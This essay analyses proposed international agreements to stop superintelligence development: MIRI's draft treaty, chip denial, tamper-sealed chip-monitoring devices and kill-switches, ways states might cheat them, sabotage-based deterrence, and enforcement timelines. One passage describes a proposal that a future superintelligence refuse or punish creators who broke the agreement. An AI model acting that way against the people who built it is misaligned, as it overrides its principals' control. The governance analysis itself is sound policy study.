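Protective Actions include hacking an AI project, seizing its chips, and using military force to disable or destroy its hardware. Any party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take such action, and the Council reviews it only afterwards. The action must be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, must follow milder measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must publicly announce its targets and what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. The other parties, including the target if it is also a party, promise not to retaliate.

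These powers also apply to countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence, since they consider superintelligence a threat to everyone wherever it is built. The legal argument is weak. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most lawyers who accept earlier action require an attack to be imminent. Training a model is hard to describe as an armed attack or a sign that one is imminent. The parties to a treaty also can't give up the rights of a country that hasn't signed it. Members would mainly learn from the provision how other members were likely to react to an attack on a non-member.

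A country could leave the MIRI agreement only if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so 12 months could give the remaining parties time to build their own capacity.

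However, a country that wants to build superintelligence is unlikely to hand over its chips first. In January 2003 North Korea claimed that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, although the treaty requires three months' notice. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the notice in 1993. Scher and colleagues accept that the later sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. They mention stronger barriers that they left out of the draft, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips. Another option is to keep important AI infrastructure in third countries as a form of escrow.

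### Would anyone enforce it?

The most serious objection is that an attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Scher and colleagues reply that force is a last resort, and that stating the consequences openly makes violations less likely. They add that the clarification procedure takes days, so parties should have less reason to attack before they know the facts. These answers are reasonable for a small country with one suspicious site, but much less convincing for China or the United States. A promise not to retaliate would be hard to keep after a foreign missile hit a data centre near a large city, and neither government could be sure that the attack was meant only to stop an AI project.

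Another objection is that the great powers would never agree to any of this. Scher and colleagues accept that in 2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to do so. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should persuade leaders who understood it, and they propose starting with smaller steps, such as secure communication channels and confidential reports on powerful systems. The two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, which suggests that the early steps are possible, but the channel doesn't require either government to give anything up.

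Countries outside the agreement could also build the banned AI themselves. In a separate post, MIRI answers that members would offer outsiders access to shared computing power and help with costs, and would refuse to sell them AI chips or buy their AI services. Denying them chips looks feasible because few companies make the essential equipment and parts. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three firms dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need. If the United States, China and their allies all joined, an outsider would find it almost impossible to make the best chips, and its existing ones would gradually wear out or become obsolete. The agreement would also forbid members' citizens from funding or assisting banned research abroad.

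MIRI wants participation in its proposed AI agreement to be at least as wide as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined that treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it and did the same. MIRI thinks a single superintelligence could be catastrophic, so four such exceptions would be far too many. The case for the agreement therefore depends on chips being much harder to obtain than nuclear technology was.

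MIRI also worries that a country might "dash for the finish line" if it thought it could build superintelligence before anyone stopped it. Other countries would probably try to sabotage the project, but if they doubted sabotage would work and still had their own chips, they might abandon the agreement and race too. Destroying all AI chips would reduce this danger, since Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding the industry might take a country a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they rely on inspection and a willingness to enforce the rules to make up for the shorter breakout time.

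A country could exceed the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues within days of expelling inspectors. Suppose the inspected site has 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The country could pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, before the five-day deadline for an explanation. That alone would not be a breakout, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit well below the level they consider dangerous. With a million chips, however, the country could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 29 days.

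### Chips that refuse

States could respond faster if AI chips enforced the rules. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposed security device that would sit beside an AI chip and monitor its work. Engineers would seal both in an enclosure that disabled the device if anyone tampered with it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes what governments would need to do before rivals could trust such devices.

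The reporting-only version of the device signs a record of the chip's work that other states can check. A chip taking part in an illegal run would keep working. The record might show within hours that the run had passed 10²⁷ operations, but governments would still have to decide on a response and carry it out. Despite its name, this version provides verification but not, by itself, a guarantee.

In the version that enforces the agreed rules, the device checks each job against them before the chip may continue. When the run reaches 10²⁷ operations, every chip working on it stops. Nobody has to detect the breach, agree on the facts or impose a penalty, so the violator gains nothing from that run. This would solve the timing problem for chips with working devices, but not for older chips without them, which governments would have to register and keep out of secret data centres.

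Someone would also need the power to change the rules, because a ceiling that is sensible in 2027 may be much too high by 2030. The designers discuss requiring agreement from either all the designated approvers or a large majority. If the United States and China both had to approve every change, neither could secretly loosen the rules or impose new ones on the other, but either could block an urgent reduction. If four of five approvers had to agree, no single country could block a change, but China might worry that America's allies would outvote it.

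Another option is to make each update expire after a fixed time, so that operators can't ignore newer rules. But the approvers might fail to agree on a replacement. If the chips then stop, either side can shut down the other's hospitals and businesses by refusing to sign. If the old rules continue, a country that benefits from them has no reason to negotiate. The designers therefore consider a basic set of rules that would apply during a disagreement and protect each party's essential rights. These rules might let chips run existing models but not train new ones.

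Each side would also have to be sure that the other could not cheat the device or use it as a weapon. One solution is to pass every instruction through two security processors, one built by each side, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a country had secretly altered 1,000 of them, the sample would include at least one altered device about 63% of the time. Sampling would make a secret training run risky because it needs many altered chips, but stealing a powerful model might need only one, which the sample would almost certainly miss.

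*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of enforcement measures. Four include kill-switches, and three include licences that chips need in order to keep running. The paper treats cutting the power to a whole monitored site as a reliable last resort, because all the site's chips are in one place. This is reliable when a company runs the site and its government wants to comply, but if the government itself has decided to break the treaty, its soldiers can keep the inspectors away from the switch.

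### Two ways to deter a breakout

Some writers think that states could deter each other without a treaty or special chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage any country's attempt to gain complete dominance through AI, so no country would expect to succeed. The rivals might start by secretly corrupting a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. The paper cites one precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

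MAIM has a large advantage over sanctions because successful sabotage stops a country from gaining the strength that may soon let it ignore punishment. Sabotage also requires no agreement between rivals and no vote in an international council.

But each country has to know what would provoke an attack, and its rivals have to be able to see when it has crossed that line. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the attacker must be able and willing to act, and that governments may be too slow to develop methods of attack. Security at AI projects would also need to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt the work. A single attack might not achieve much, because developers save copies of a model during training and can restart from the latest one.

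*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and computer security could make secret sabotage impossible. That would leave missiles as states' only threat, which would be dangerously unstable. A country that expected its rival to reach that level of security might attack while methods short of missiles still worked. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) also offers little to a small country that has given up frontier AI, since such a country probably can't sabotage an American or Chinese project itself and would depend on another great power to do so.

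Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that a future superintelligence could itself punish a party that breaks an agreement on AI. Governments, companies and the public would declare in advance that anyone who breaks such an agreement should lose more than they gained. A superintelligence that shared ordinary human values would learn of this declaration, probably from its training data, and might refuse to reward creators who had broken the agreement, or might even punish them. If it didn't care about their treachery, its creators could not trust it, so Manheim thinks they would be foolish to build it.

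The punishment for cheating must exceed the gain, whoever imposes it, because a cheat may escape punishment. If cheating is worth 50, a punishment of 60 deters only if the chance of receiving it is above 83%, while a punishment of 200 deters if the chance is above 25%.

It is harder to believe that the AI would punish violators. A government might build an AI that obeys its orders and ignores everyone else's agreements. Manheim says that this would be disastrous for its creators too, but a government confident that it could control its AI would disagree, and such a government is the most likely to cheat. The threat also can't help a restrained party before superintelligence exists. Manheim accepts that his proposal is not enough to ensure safety and expects it to shift incentives only slightly. Trying it would at least require almost no resources, unlike preparing to bomb data centres.

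### Can the response arrive in time?

Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors need 30 days to detect a violation, governments need another 30 to agree on the facts, and the penalty takes 90 more to have an effect. The whole response takes 150 days. If the violator needs 200 days to gain a lasting advantage (its breakout time), enforcement succeeds with 50 days to spare. If it needs only 120, it gains that advantage 30 days before the penalty has an effect.

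If breakout takes 120 days, the parties have to cut more than 30 days from the response for enforcement to succeed. The table shows how much time they might save at each stage. The costs in it are invented.

| Delay | Now | After the improvement | Yearly cost | Cost per day saved | Total response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the violation | 30 days | 15 days | $300 million for more inspectors and sensors | $20 million | 135 days |
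| Agreeing on the facts | 30 days | 10 days | $20 million for a permanent panel with fixed deadlines | $1 million | 130 days |
| Making the penalty work | 90 days | 45 days | $90 million to prepare it in advance | $2 million | 105 days |

Time spent agreeing on the facts is the easiest delay to cut, per day saved. The parties can do much of this in the treaty by naming the experts and setting deadlines like those in the MIRI draft. But this alone leaves a response time of 130 days, which is still too slow. Even an instant decision would leave 120 days, with no margin. Shortening the time it takes to prepare the penalty is the easiest single change that makes the response fast enough, and this is also the longest delay, so there is more to cut.

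Before anyone breaks the agreement, governments could pass sanctions laws and decide who will compensate companies for lost trade. Chip exporters could sell under short licences that lapse unless officials renew them, so that deliveries stop without a new decision. The snapback procedure in the Iran deal used the same idea for sanctions. The main disadvantage is that governments lose some freedom to bargain. A mistaken accusation also does more damage if the penalty follows quickly. It would therefore be sensible to begin with easily reversed steps, such as holding back a shipment, and leave permanent ones until the facts are clear.

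The average detection time can also be misleading, because some violations will take much longer to find. Suppose inspectors have the same chance of finding a violation each day and take 30 days on average. With a breakout time of 120 days and a faster penalty, they have to detect the violation within 45 days, which they would do about 78% of the time. If the parties also agree on the facts faster, inspectors have 65 days and would succeed about 89% of the time. The extra $20 million a year would probably be well spent.

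A response that is fast enough at first can become too slow as breakout time falls. In Gan's main example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 months if it starts cheating two years into the pause. A 150-day response would still be just fast enough. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months from the start, or about 134 days, so a 150-day response would be too slow. In the same model, if the leader needs one month to restart its own programme after discovering the breach, the last date at which the pause can hold moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8. A two-month delay moves it to month 10.9.
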